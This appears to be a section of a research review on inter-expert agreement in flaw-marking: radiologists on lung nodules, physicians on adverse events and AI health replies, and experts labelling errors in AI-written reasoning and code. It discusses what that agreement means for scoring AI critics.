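| One radiologist | 29 (41%) | 17 (29%) | 775 (29%) |
| Two | 15 (21%) | 12 (20%) | 488 (18%) |
| Three | 3 (4%) | 3 (5%) | 481 (18%) |
| All four | 24 (34%) | 27 (46%) | 911 (34%) |
| **Total** | **71** | **59** | **2,655** |

All four radiologists agreed on only about a third of the nodules in the database. Unanimity becomes harder with each extra reader, so this figure understates how well any two radiologists agree. The same counts also give the positive agreement between pairs. In the blinded round, the 71 nodules received 164 marks. Comparing each mark with the other three radiologists' readings gives 492 comparisons, and in 336 of them, or 68%, the other radiologist had also marked the nodule. The figure rises to 77% after the unblinded round and is 72% for the whole database.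 Positive agreement equals F1, so a radiologist scored like an AI critic against a colleague's blinded marks would typically get about 68%.

The second round also helps to separate misses from disputes. In the blinded round, there were 120 instances in which a radiologist did not mark a spot as a nodule of at least 3 mm but a colleague did. After seeing their colleagues' marks, the radiologists changed their minds in only 15 of these instances, and they had left the spot unmarked in only ten of those 15. They also withdrew 21 of their own 164 marks. Most of the disagreement about larger nodules therefore remained, which suggests that the radiologists disputed what counted as a nodule more often than they overlooked one, although some may have been reluctant to back down.

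Including smaller nodules and other abnormalities, radiologists added a mark where they had left a blank 350 times. Armato and colleagues could not tell whether the radiologist had failed to see the lesion or had seen it and decided that it fitted none of the three categories.

Radiologists varied widely in how much they changed their marks after seeing their colleagues' marks. One went from marking 47% of the lesions in the scans they read to marking 88.5%, while another went only from 32% to 35%. Average agreement (kappa) across all categories rose from 0.25 to 0.39, but agreement between these two radiologists fell from 0.36 to 0.25. For 29 lesions, the only radiologist who had made a mark in the blinded round removed it after seeing that no one else had made one, while at least one colleague added a mark after seeing theirs.

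Some of the disagreement was about size. Radiologists who saw the same spot might measure it as slightly above or slightly below 3 mm, a cutoff the organisers had chosen for practical reasons. In the full database, Armato and colleagues counted 2,669 nodules that at least one radiologist had put in the larger category. All four had put 928 of these in that category. If marks in either size category count, all four had marked 1,547 of the 2,669 (58%). The organisers had also left "nodule" undefined because they doubted that words could capture it, so each radiologist used their own judgement of what counted as one.

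Some marks were mistakes in using the software. Armato, Roberts and colleagues (2007), in a second paper called *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, checked the final marks on 100 scans for signs of trouble, such as a mark outside the lungs or two marks by one radiologist on the same lesion. They found 105 problems in 45 scans and sent each back to the radiologist responsible. The radiologists corrected 101 of them. After the corrections, 21 of the 829 lesions that at least one radiologist had labelled as nodules no longer had that label from anyone. In each of the other four problems, three radiologists had marked a larger nodule and the fourth confirmed that they had intentionally marked nothing.

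### When two marks count as the same nodule

To count how many radiologists marked each nodule, someone must decide which marks refer to the same nodule. For their published counts, Armato and colleagues had an investigator judge by eye whether marks belonged to one continuous lesion, and they warned that a different grouping would have changed the results slightly. The public files don't link one radiologist's marks to another's, so later users have to group them again. The standardised version from The Cancer Imaging Archive groups them with clustering software. Differences in grouping may explain why Wang and colleagues counted 2,655 nodules instead of 2,669.

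Researchers who test detection software on the scans need a similar rule for matching its marks to the radiologists'. Armato and colleagues list three examples:

- The two areas overlap by more than 50%.
- The centre of the software's mark lies inside the radiologist's outline.
- The two centres are less than 5 mm apart.

These rules can produce different results for the same marks. In the invented examples below, the nodule and the software's mark are circles of equal size, and the overlap is the share of the nodule that the mark covers.

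| Nodule | Distance between centres | Overlap | More than 50% overlap? | Centre inside? | Within 5 mm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm across | 2.5 mm | 49% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 mm across | 4 mm | 22% | No | No | Yes |
| 20 mm across | 6 mm | 62% | Yes | Yes | No |

The 5 mm rule is strict for large nodules but lenient for small ones, and it would mostly be lenient in this database because 85.7% of the nodules that Wang and colleagues counted were less than 10 mm across. The result of a 50% overlap rule depends on how overlap is defined. If it is the shared area divided by the total area that the two circles cover together, as in the Jaccard coefficient, all three examples fail.

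A stricter rule also changes the number of nodules counted. Suppose all four radiologists mark one nodule, but two place their marks slightly to the left and two slightly to the right. A loose rule gives one nodule with four votes, and a strict rule gives two nodules with two votes each, so the strict rule raises the total and lowers the number of unanimous nodules. A rule that is too loose can merge two separate nodules and count a disagreement as agreement.

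Sometimes the radiologists disagreed about how many nodules there were. In 12 places in the database, at least one radiologist saw two larger nodules where another saw a single long one. In another place, three radiologists saw three nodules and the fourth saw one. In six more, one radiologist saw a single nodule where another saw a nodule with a smaller nodule or other abnormality beside it. These 19 places are few among more than 2,600 nodules, so the radiologists disagreed far less about location than about what counts as a nodule. Nodules are usually compact and surrounded by air-filled lung, which makes them easy to point to. The radiologists differed more on exactly where a nodule's edge was, and an earlier study by the same group found that outlines varied much more between radiologists than between drawing programs.

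Breast tissue has fewer natural boundaries. In *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, three pathologists marked the regions that supported their diagnoses on digital versions of the 240 slides. They then met several times to agree on a diagnosis and a set of regions for each slide, which produced 428 regions in all. A flaw in a long argument may be more like these regions than like a nodule, since it can begin with a vague definition and cause a false statement only several steps later.

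### How many readers find the nodules

Geijer and Geijer's review includes three studies of how many more nodules radiologists found when their independent readings of the same chest CTs were combined. In Wormanns's 2005 study of low-dose scans, one radiologist found 64% of the nodules, two together found 79%, and three found 87%. In Rubin's study of 20 scans, one radiologist found 50% and two found 63%. In an earlier paper by Wormanns, apparently on the same patients as the 2005 study, one found 54% and two found 67%.

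A second reader helped less than he would have if readers missed nodules independently. If each of Wormanns's readers in 2005 had independently missed 36% of the nodules, two together would have missed 13% (0.36²) and found 87%, but it took three readers to find that many. In Rubin's study, two independent readers with 50% sensitivity would have found 75%, but the actual figure was 63%. So readers tend to miss the same nodules, presumably the faint ones and those next to blood vessels. Similarly, adding annotators with similar training may leave the same kinds of flaw unmarked.

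These percentages come from unusual material. Wormanns's study had only nine patients, who averaged about 50 nodules each (457 in total), and its images were 5 mm slices, which can hide small nodules. The percentages also depend on who decided what counted as a nodule. In Rubin's study, two chest radiologists set the reference standard with the help of detection software. A single reader using software found 76% to 85% of the nodules, a larger share than two readers found without it, but this result may partly reflect the software's role in defining the nodules. An AI critic's score could be inflated in the same way if a similar model helped write the reference labels.

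More readers also raise more false alarms if a mark from any one of them is enough to flag a case. In Quekel's study of lung cancer on 100 chest X-rays, also in the review, a second independent reader raised the share of cancers found from 33% to 46%. The share of cancer-free X-rays correctly read as clear fell from 92% to 87%.

The table below uses counts by Wang and colleagues to show the effect of having fewer radiologists in LIDC-IDRI. It gives the average number of larger nodules for every possible choice of one, two or three of the four radiologists on each scan.

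| Radiologists | Nodules marked by at least one | Nodules marked by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| 2 | 2,186 | 1,233 |
| 3 | 2,461 | 1,031 |
| 4 | 2,655 | 911 |

The fourth radiologist still adds almost 200 nodules, or 8%, so the list was probably not complete. Armato and colleagues expected that a fifth radiologist might have added more. The radiologists made these final marks after seeing one another's, so the two columns would probably be even further apart if the readings had been completely independent.

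Developers who use the database must choose whether their software should find only the nodules that all four radiologists marked or the nearly three times as many that at least one marked, and the software's score will depend on that choice. *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules*, whose data came from the archive in July 2026, still uses the radiologists' outlines as its reference.

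### Test conditions and the panel's authority

Specialists in a study work under unusual conditions. Elmore's pathologists had one slide per biopsy and could not order extra stains or ask a colleague, as they might have with a difficult case at work. The LIDC radiologists knew nothing about the patients and could view the lungs only in horizontal slices. But the pathologists had as much time as they wanted and knew researchers would compare their answers with an expert panel's.

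A lack of background information may have only a small effect on specialists' readings. Brady describes a study by Tudor and colleagues in which five experienced radiologists read the same X-rays twice, five months apart. Their accuracy was 77% without clinical information and 80% with it, and agreement between them also improved only modestly. The readings with clinical information always came second, so the gains could partly come from having seen the X-rays before.

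A more basic difficulty is that the reference diagnosis is also an opinion. Elmore's three panel members had unanimously agreed on only 180 of the 240 slides before they met. Their first readings matched the final consensus 90.3% of the time, but this overstates their accuracy relative to the other pathologists, because the consensus started from those readings. On 17 of the other 60 slides, the panel's final diagnosis differed from the one the participating pathologists chose most often. When Elmore and colleagues substituted the participants' most common diagnosis for these 17 slides, the overall results changed little. They also acknowledged that there was no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did.

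Discussion can still improve on a vote. One slide showed mostly DCIS, with a tiny area where the cancer had begun to spread into the surrounding tissue. Two of the three panel members missed that area at first, so a majority vote on their independent readings would have given the wrong category. When they met, they confirmed that the cancer was invasive. People could recognise the invasive area once somebody pointed it out. A disagreement about whether slightly odd cells amount to atypia is harder to resolve by discussion, because everyone may already be looking at the same cells.

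Following up patients doesn't always settle disagreements between specialists. LIDC-IDRI has diagnoses for only 268 of its 1,018 scans, and the organisers did not match them to individual nodules, so a cancer diagnosis doesn't show which of the disputed spots was the cancer. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes 13 British and Irish specialists who reviewed ten breast biopsies on which local groups had failed to agree. In all ten cases, the tissue that surgeons or radiologists later removed contained no atypia, and the next annual mammogram was normal. The first sample might still have contained atypia, because the biopsy could have removed all of it.

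## Physicians judging whether care or advice was faulty

A doctor who reviews a hospital record already has the facts in writing and has to decide whether someone made a mistake. This is closer to an AI critic's task than reading a scan, where a radiologist can miss a nodule by failing to see it. Researchers have long used such record reviews to estimate how many patients are harmed by medical care. More recently, AI developers have asked physicians to judge medical advice written by models.

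### Agreement on whether care caused harm

The large surveys count adverse events, which are injuries caused at least in part by medical care. An adverse event can happen without a mistake, as when a patient reacts badly to a drug that was the right choice. Reviewers therefore decide separately whether the care was negligent or whether better care would have prevented the injury. In the best-known survey, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Brennan, Leape and colleagues reviewed 30,121 records from 51 hospitals (*Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, 1991).

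Localio and colleagues (1996), in *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care*, compared 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians working independently in New York State. Both physicians found an adverse event in 757 cases, but in 971 they disagreed sharply about whether there had been one. Positive agreement was therefore at most 61% (1,514/2,485), even though sharp disagreements made up only 12.9% of all cases. Counting the milder disagreements would lower positive agreement further.

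The physicians agreed most about wound infections and least about harm from a missed diagnosis or omitted treatment. A wound infection appears in the record, but to identify an omission, a reviewer has to judge what a competent doctor would have done. Reviewers of AI-written work may face the same difficulty when the flaw is a missing step or an unconsidered alternative.

Some reviewers are also much more likely than others to blame the care. Even after adjustment for differences in their cases, individual physicians in Localio's study found at least slight evidence of an adverse event in 9.9% to 43.7% of the cases they reviewed. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, ruled out differences in cases as an explanation by giving the same 319 reports to 30 American and Canadian physicians. Each report described a patient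 who had a new or worsening problem after leaving hospital. The physicians rated the evidence that medical care caused the problem from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more counted as an adverse event.

One physician found adverse events in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. Neither experience nor country of practice explained the differences. All 30 physicians blamed the disease in seven cases, but they never all blamed the care. The most who did so was 28, in one case.

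Kappa for the whole group was 0.28. When reviewers are pooled, positive agreement equals p + κ(1 − p), where p is the share of ratings that are flags. Here p was 0.397, so positive agreement was about 57%. The physicians' individual flagging rates suggest that differences in general leniency accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their verdicts. Much more came from disagreement about particular cases, and lenient physicians flagged some cases that stricter colleagues cleared.

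Forster and colleagues had no independent evidence of which patients the care had harmed, so they used latent class analysis, which looks for the division into true and false cases that best fits the reviewers' votes. They estimated that about 46% of the cases were true adverse events, and that an average reviewer would flag 64% of these and clear 83% of the others. On these estimates, a case flagged by one reviewer has a 77% chance of being a true adverse event. The chance falls to 59% if a second reviewer clears the case, and rises to 98% if two more reviewers also flag it.

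Those probabilities are probably too optimistic because they assume that reviewers err independently. If they did, all 30 would clear a case without an adverse event only 0.4% of the time (0.83³⁰), and fewer than one unanimous clearance would be expected among the 319 cases, but there were seven. Reviewers evidently find the same cases easy or hard, just as the radiologists tended to miss the same nodules, so extra reviewers help less than the calculation suggests.

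### Agreement on whether better care would have prevented it

In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (2018), Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues had a Dutch hospital committee re-review 50 records of patients who had died, without access to its earlier verdicts. One member examined each record and presented it to the others, and the committee then decided together. It found adverse events in 25 records the first time and 28 the second, with 22 in common, for a positive agreement of 83%. Agreement was similar whether the same member presented the case both times (kappa 0.61) or a different one did (0.66).

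The presenter seemed to matter much more when the committee decided whether an event was preventable. With the same presenter, it reached the same conclusion in 10 of 12 cases, compared with 5 of 11 when the presenter changed. These counts are reconstructed from the kappas (0.64 and 0.03) and the overall totals. The paper reports 57% agreement for the first group, which must be an error because kappa cannot exceed percent agreement. With so few cases, the contrast could be due to chance, but Klein and colleagues plausibly suggest that it arose because the committee had no clear definition of "preventable".

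In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, too, reviewers agreed with themselves better than with others. An expert team re-reviewed 25 patients' records after a year, and the kappa between its new and earlier findings on whether a drug had caused harm was 0.74. The kappa between different teams was only 0.24. This suggests that the disagreement comes more from different ideas of what to count than from lapses of attention.

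Judging whether a patient who died could have been saved is even harder. Hayward and Hofer had doctors review 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the reviewers thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but called only 6% "probably or definitely preventable". The estimate varies almost fourfold depending on how much certainty is required.

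APSF (2001), the newsletter of an American anaesthesia safety foundation, printed a reply whose author suggested that the reviewers may have wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that medicine was safer than people said. The author was still struck by how close the 6% was to the 8% in the Harvard study. But two surveys can have similar rates even if their reviewers would disagree about which deaths were preventable. An AI critic is scored on individual flaws, so similar overall rates are weak evidence that the labels are reliable enough for scoring.

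Agreement after a discussion doesn't show that other reviewers would reach the same verdict. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, kappa between three reviewers ranged from 0.14 to 0.33 at first and from 0.62 to 0.76 after they re-rated cases. For *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, a nurse independently reviewed 35 records and agreed with the original reviewers on 30, and after a closer look there was consensus on all 35. However, Klein and colleagues cite a study by Hofer in which discussion within pairs of reviewers barely improved overall reliability, with kappa rising from 0.36 to 0.40.

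### Knowing how the case ended

Chart reviewers usually know what happened to the patient. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested how much this influences them, using 21 cases in which patients had been injured under anaesthesia. For each case, they wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the cases at random into two sets and had 112 anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

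Changing the described injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. The experiment could not show whether a severe outcome made the anaesthetists too harsh or a mild one made them too lenient, because they all knew the outcome when they rated the care.

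*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) included that comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, to read that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. The table shows how many doctors rated the care as adequate in each of three cases, with the quality level the researchers had assigned beforehand in brackets.

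| Case | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Knowing the outcome seems to distort doctors' verdicts in both directions. A bad outcome made many doctors judge the good care in the abdominal pain case more harshly, while a good outcome made some more forgiving of the poor care in the chest pain case. In a fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no difference. Plaum and colleagues think this is because the doctors recognised that the bad outcome was very rare.

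A bad outcome can be legitimate evidence when a record is incomplete, since it may point to something the record leaves out. A reviewer can also use it to judge how risky a decision was, but one patient's outcome is weak evidence of risk, and the doctors gave it a lot of weight. Those who read that the patient with abdominal pain had done badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among those who read nothing about the outcome.

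Outcomes also affect how many flaws experts list. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, asked 62 supervisors to assess trainee doctors in six invented cases. In one, the trainee assumes that a breathless patient has pneumonia and never considers a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers on antibiotics or gets worse because of a clot. Across the six cases, supervisors made 1.80 critical points on average when the patient recovered and 2.35 when the patient came to harm. The average grade fell from 6.26 to 5.25 out of 10, where 6 is a pass.

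About 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's reasoning, not the result. Their criticisms would therefore have looked independent of the outcome, even though it had prompted some of them. It is hard to say which version of the case drew more accurate comments. The trainee made the same oversight in both, so the bad outcome may have helped some supervisors notice a real flaw that others missed or forgave.

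In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked 37 physicians to look for cognitive biases, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, in eight accounts of how a doctor reached a diagnosis. The physicians disagreed about which biases were present, and they found twice as many when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong. Experience does not appear to protect against this effect. Plaum and colleagues found no difference by years of practice, and senior doctors were as prone to it as junior ones in a British study by Banham-Hall and Stevens, which St Emlyn's summarises in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*.

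People who mark errors in AI-written work often know whether the final answer was right. They may then flag doubtful steps in a solution that failed and accept equally doubtful steps in one that succeeded. If every annotator knows the answer, they may also agree with one another more than they otherwise would, because the same information biases them all in the same direction.

### Physicians grading AI-written advice

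HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well AI models handle health questions. To check the grading, physicians read a conversation and a model's reply and marked whether the reply met a given criterion, such as asking for missing information, sending people to emergency care when they need it, or expressing uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The judgments came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

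The closest thing to a flaw here is an unmet criterion, which physicians reported in 23% of judgments. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, so when one physician judged a criterion "not met", the other agreed only about half the time (positive agreement was about 1 − 22.5/(2 × 23), or 51%). This is only a rough guide to how well physicians agree about errors, because the criteria describe good advice in general, and a reply that fails one by not asking a useful question may contain nothing false.

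Borgohain and Mariathas then used a statistical model to divide up the variation in the met/not-met labels. They attributed 2.4% to the physician and 15.8% to the criterion, and left 81.8% unexplained. The physicians were therefore about equally lenient overall, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders barely changed the disagreement rate. Differences in leniency mattered several times as much among Forster's chart reviewers, perhaps because they had to decide for themselves how much evidence was enough, while HealthBench's physicians had a specific criterion to apply.

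The 15.8% reflects that replies meet some criteria much more often than others, which doesn't explain why physicians disagree. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled whether physicians disagreed on a case, the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method. Disagreement was slightly more common when the criteria called for a value judgment. Medical specialty explained little, and a statistical model trained on numerical representations of the full text predicted disagreements no better than chance.

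Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as a mixture of physicians' differing judgments about particular cases and their inconsistency from one occasion to the next. But their model has no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes differences between replies that physicians agree about. For example, if both physicians judge that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, the labels vary between replies even though the physicians agree on each one.

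The published figures allow a rough correction. Since 23% of labels are "not met", the total variance is 0.23 × 0.77, or 0.177. The average variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, about 0.113, or 63% of the total. Subtracting the physicians' 2.4% leaves about 61% for disagreement specific to the case.

| Source of variation in the labels | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Criterion | 16% |
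| Differences between replies that both physicians recognise | 21% |
| Physicians' general leniency | 2% |
| Disagreement specific to the case | 61% |

About a quarter of the 81.8% is therefore agreement about which replies are better. The rest is still the largest part of the variation, so Borgohain and Mariathas are right that most disagreement depends on the case rather than on the grader or the criterion.

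### How much of the disagreement could be removed

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", meaning that better criteria or a different choice of physicians would do little to raise it. One of their results suggests a partial exception. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had labelled the type of uncertainty in the user's question. Graders disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, and 28.0% of those where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high in the last group as in the first.

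One possible explanation for why real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference is that physicians can agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty, even if they would treat the patient differently. But if the user leaves out an important fact, one grader may assume the likely answer while another expects the model to ask. Borderline breast biopsies are different because the pathologist has to choose one category for tissue that lies between two.

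Borgohain and Mariathas play down the effect of missing information because the uncertainty labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. That measure can make a useful intervention look trivial. It reflects how well the labels predict each yes-or-no outcome, and even someone who knew that a case had exactly a 28% chance of causing disagreement could not say whether it would. If supplying the missing information lowered the disagreement rate in the affected cases from 28.0% to 13.2%, the number of disputed cases in the whole set would fall from about 1,640 to 1,130, or by nearly a third.

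No one has tested whether it would fall that far. Questions with missing information may differ from the rest in other ways, and the physicians may have applied different criteria to them. Still, a possible reduction of this size is hard to reconcile with a largely structural ceiling. The other features didn't predict disagreement, but that is also only weak evidence for such a ceiling, because a better measure of the case might predict it.

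Physicians also disagreed more about replies of middling quality than about very good or very bad ones. Part of this pattern comes from how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality. They used the share of physicians who passed a reply, and a share near 50% means the physicians disagreed. When they left the case in question out of the quality measure, the pattern was much weaker but remained.

The larger unknown is how often a physician would give a different verdict when grading the same case again, since none of them graded a case twice. If physicians changed their verdicts in about 22% of cases, that inconsistency alone could account for all the disagreement between them. If they changed their verdicts in 5%, it would account for less than a quarter of the disagreement, and the rest would come from stable differences in judgment.

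Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency might make up 20% to 40% of the leftover. They base this on the study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. In other tasks, the clinicians who re-read chest X-rays were also inconsistent, but the expert team that looked for drug reactions largely repeated its earlier findings and differed much more from other teams. Judging a written reply seems closer to reviewing a record than to classifying cells, so the pathology figure may be a poor guide.

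### Short answers with a reference to compare

Physicians agree more when the question is narrower. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) had five AI models answer fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards used by German medical students. Ten physicians independently marked each answer to 200 of the questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. They agreed on 84.1% of answers, with an average kappa of 0.61.

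The answers were only a word or a short term, and the physicians could see the flashcard's own answer. The instructions told them to treat it as guidance and judge each response on its merits, but it gave them all the same starting point. Even so, they disagreed on about one answer in six. They also had to mark vague or incomplete answers as incorrect, which leaves room for dispute about how much precision a question requires. The same physicians agreed much less when they rated each question as easy, medium or hard (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21). Benchmark builders who choose questions by one expert's sense of difficulty might therefore end up with quite different tests depending on the expert.

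Two physicians rated the answers to each of a further 3,600 questions. Their ratings produced no majority for 2,770 of the 18,000 answers, so a tenth physician supplied another vote. That vote produced a majority for 2,537 of them, which means one person's judgment decided about 14% of the labels in this part of the benchmark. The published majority labels don't show whether the physicians were unanimous or split two to one, but the dataset includes the individual ratings.

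The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest group of questions to 13.7% on the hardest. HealthBench's physicians could only choose "met" or "not met", so some of its disputed cases may come from graders who were unsure and had to guess.

Agreement about errors also depended on how good the model was. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, got most answers wrong, and the physicians' positive agreement on "incorrect" was about 94%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five models, it was about 71%. Errors were less common in Gemini's answers, so each disagreement lowered the figure more, and the physicians also disagreed more often. If this pattern holds as models improve, labels from equally careful experts will become a less reliable standard for scoring critics.

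## Experts marking errors in AI-written reasoning and code

HealthBench's physicians judged whether a whole reply met a criterion. An AI critic usually has to point to the sentence, step or line that is wrong, and experts have done the same for several benchmarks. *FindTheFlaws*, which Recchia and colleagues built for research on scalable oversight, combines five such datasets.

| Dataset | Work under review | Where the flaws came from | Who judged it |
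|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 answers to medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians per answer |
| CELS | 452 short arguments about law, surgery and the Lojban language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, arguing for right and wrong answers | Two or three experts per sentence |
| Python650 | 648 programs, with arguments for and against each | Bugs that GPT-4 planted in half the programs, and errors in its arguments | Two programmers per program |
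| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct and flawed solutions to 191 science questions | GPT-4 drafts that experts made subtler | 20 specialists, 17 with PhDs |
| Modified TheoremQA | Correct and flawed solutions to 95 maths and science questions | Errors that GPT-4 planted | The research team |

CELS gives the most detailed data on agreement because experts judged every sentence. For each of 113 questions with two possible answers, two models argued for both answers, so half the arguments defended the wrong one. Reviewers marked any sentence that seemed illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong, and explained the problem. A surgical resident and a British general practitioner reviewed the surgery arguments. The reviewers for Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar, were an expert who had chaired the committee that defines it and a speaker with four years' experience. Three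 American lawyers reviewed the contract law arguments, and another three reviewed the evidence law arguments. The reviewers worked independently, except that the surgical resident could see the general practitioner's conclusions on five of the 55 surgery questions.

### Agreement on single sentences

Both surgery reviewers flagged 598 of the 2,383 sentences, neither flagged 1,306, and only one flagged the remaining 479. They agreed on 79.9% of sentences, with a reported kappa of 0.577. Positive agreement was 71% (1,196/1,675), close to the 68% for chest radiologists marking lung nodules without seeing one another's marks. Of the 1,077 sentences that at least one reviewer flagged, 44% were flagged by only one.

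| Subject | Sentences | Labelled flawed | Labelled sound | Disputed | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 2,383 | 598 | 1,306 | 479 | 0.58 | 71% |
| Law | 522 | 196 | 223 | 103 | 0.52 | about 71% |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 1,102 | 528 | 308 | 0.66 | 88% |

The 80.3% agreement that Recchia and colleagues report for law needs adjusting because it counts a two-to-one vote for a flaw as agreement. They labelled a sentence as flawed if at least two of the three lawyers flagged it. The kappa for all three lawyers implies that they unanimously flagged about 119 of the 299 sentences that anyone flagged. Any two lawyers would have agreed on about 77% of sentences, and their positive agreement would have been about the same as in surgery.

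Positive agreement was higher for Lojban, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were bad at the language and flaws were common. Both reviewers flagged 57% of the sentences. The formal grammar may also have helped, since software can check whether a Lojban sentence is grammatical. But the second reviewer objected that for 18 of the 48 questions, neither of the two possible answers was right, because both broke a rule of sentence construction. The first reviewer replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking such a rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. In the conference version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues count only 1,218 of the 1,938 Lojban sentences as reliable, so this dispute about the rules affected more than twice as many sentences as the reviewers' disagreements about individual sentences.

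One reviewer seems to have made nearly all of the 479 disputed flags on the surgery sentences. The kappa of 0.577 is almost the highest value that the counts allow, which would mean that one reviewer flagged about 45% of sentences and the other about 25%. By the same calculation, one reviewer made about 280 of the 308 disputed flags for Lojban. This inference is tentative, because the reported kappa for one subset of the surgery sentences is slightly higher than the counts permit. If it is right, one surgery reviewer either read more carefully or had a broader idea of what counts as misleading, rather than both reviewers overlooking a few flaws at random. Requiring both to flag a sentence then amounts to using only the marks of the reviewer who flagged fewer sentences.

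### How well the agreed labels hold up

Recchia and colleagues excluded the disputed sentences when they tested models. They also had three more clinicians each review the sentences in 20 of the surgery arguments. The majority vote of these clinicians matched the label on 91.1% of the 168 sentences on which the first two reviewers had agreed.

The match is weaker when only flaws are counted. The published percentages imply that the three clinicians' vote flagged 35 of the 39 sentences labelled as flawed and 11 of the 129 labelled as sound. The table scores these new experts as if they were AI critics. The last column gives the share of labelled flaws where they also described the same problem as the original reviewer, as judged by a Claude model that compared the two explanations.

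| Subject | New experts | Labelled flaws | Recall | Precision | Same problem described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 39 | 90% | 76% | 85% |
| Law | One lawyer per sentence | 196 | 82% | 95% | 59% |
| Lojban | One speaker per sentence | 98 | 87% | 99% | 87% |

These scores are probably better than the same experts would achieve on the full set, because the sentences most likely to cause disagreement had already been removed. The surgery score also comes from a vote, which evens out individual quirks. Even so, about a quarter of the clinicians' flags were on sentences that both original reviewers had passed.

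Experts who flagged the same sentence usually had the same objection, though less often in law. Explanations matched for all 85 of the Lojban flaws that the new expert caught and 33 of the 35 in surgery, but only about 115 of the 160 in law. A legal argument can state the wrong rule or apply the right rule badly, and two lawyers may well mention different failings in the same sentence.

Agreement was much lower for the medical exam answers. Outside clinicians described the same error as the reference label in only 34.4% of 125 flawed answers. One reason is that they recognised only 44% of these answers as flawed. The answers were also long and usually commented on all five options, so there was more than one thing to criticise. The reference description came from a single clinician, and the Claude model judging matches had instructions to accept one only if both explanations explicitly mentioned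 the same errors. A low score could therefore mean that two clinicians made different but equally valid criticisms. OpenAI's o3-mini, a now outdated model from early 2025, matched the reference in 66% of cases, so an expert's score is not an upper limit for critics.

### Discarded questions and checkable programs

Recchia and colleagues discarded 97 medical questions because neither clinician gave the official answer. The two clinicians gave the same answer to 60.8% of all the questions but to only 51.8% of the 222 that remained. These rates imply that on about 79 of the 97 discarded questions, the clinicians independently chose the same answer, which differed from the official one.

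The official answers may still have been right. The clinicians had also read GPT-4's answers, and the team had deliberately picked questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, so a persuasive wrong answer could have led both clinicians to the same mistake. One clinician, who reviewed every question, agreed with GPT-4 on 69.1% of the first 149. After the team told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions, this clinician's agreement fell to 57.6% on the other 170. The drop could partly reflect differences between the two sets of questions, and the other clinicians showed no such shift. Still, it suggests that annotators' beliefs about a model can affect how many flaws they find in its work.

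The programs in Python650 were far easier to judge. Two programmers agreed 96.6% of the time on whether a program was correct, with a kappa of 0.93. Each had to support the verdict with either one test case that the program failed or four that it passed. A computer science lecturer decided the 32 cases in which the programmers disagreed or both rejected the original label.

The same programmers then reviewed GPT-4's written arguments about the programs and agreed much less often. The hardest cases were 314 arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. For most of these, only one of the two programmers noticed a flaw, and their explanations matched in 26.4% of cases. The explanations matched in 59.6% of cases when the argument's verdict was wrong. A reader who sees a wrong verdict knows that the argument must contain an error. The programmers had the same expertise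 in both tasks, but an explanation can't be tested the way a program can.

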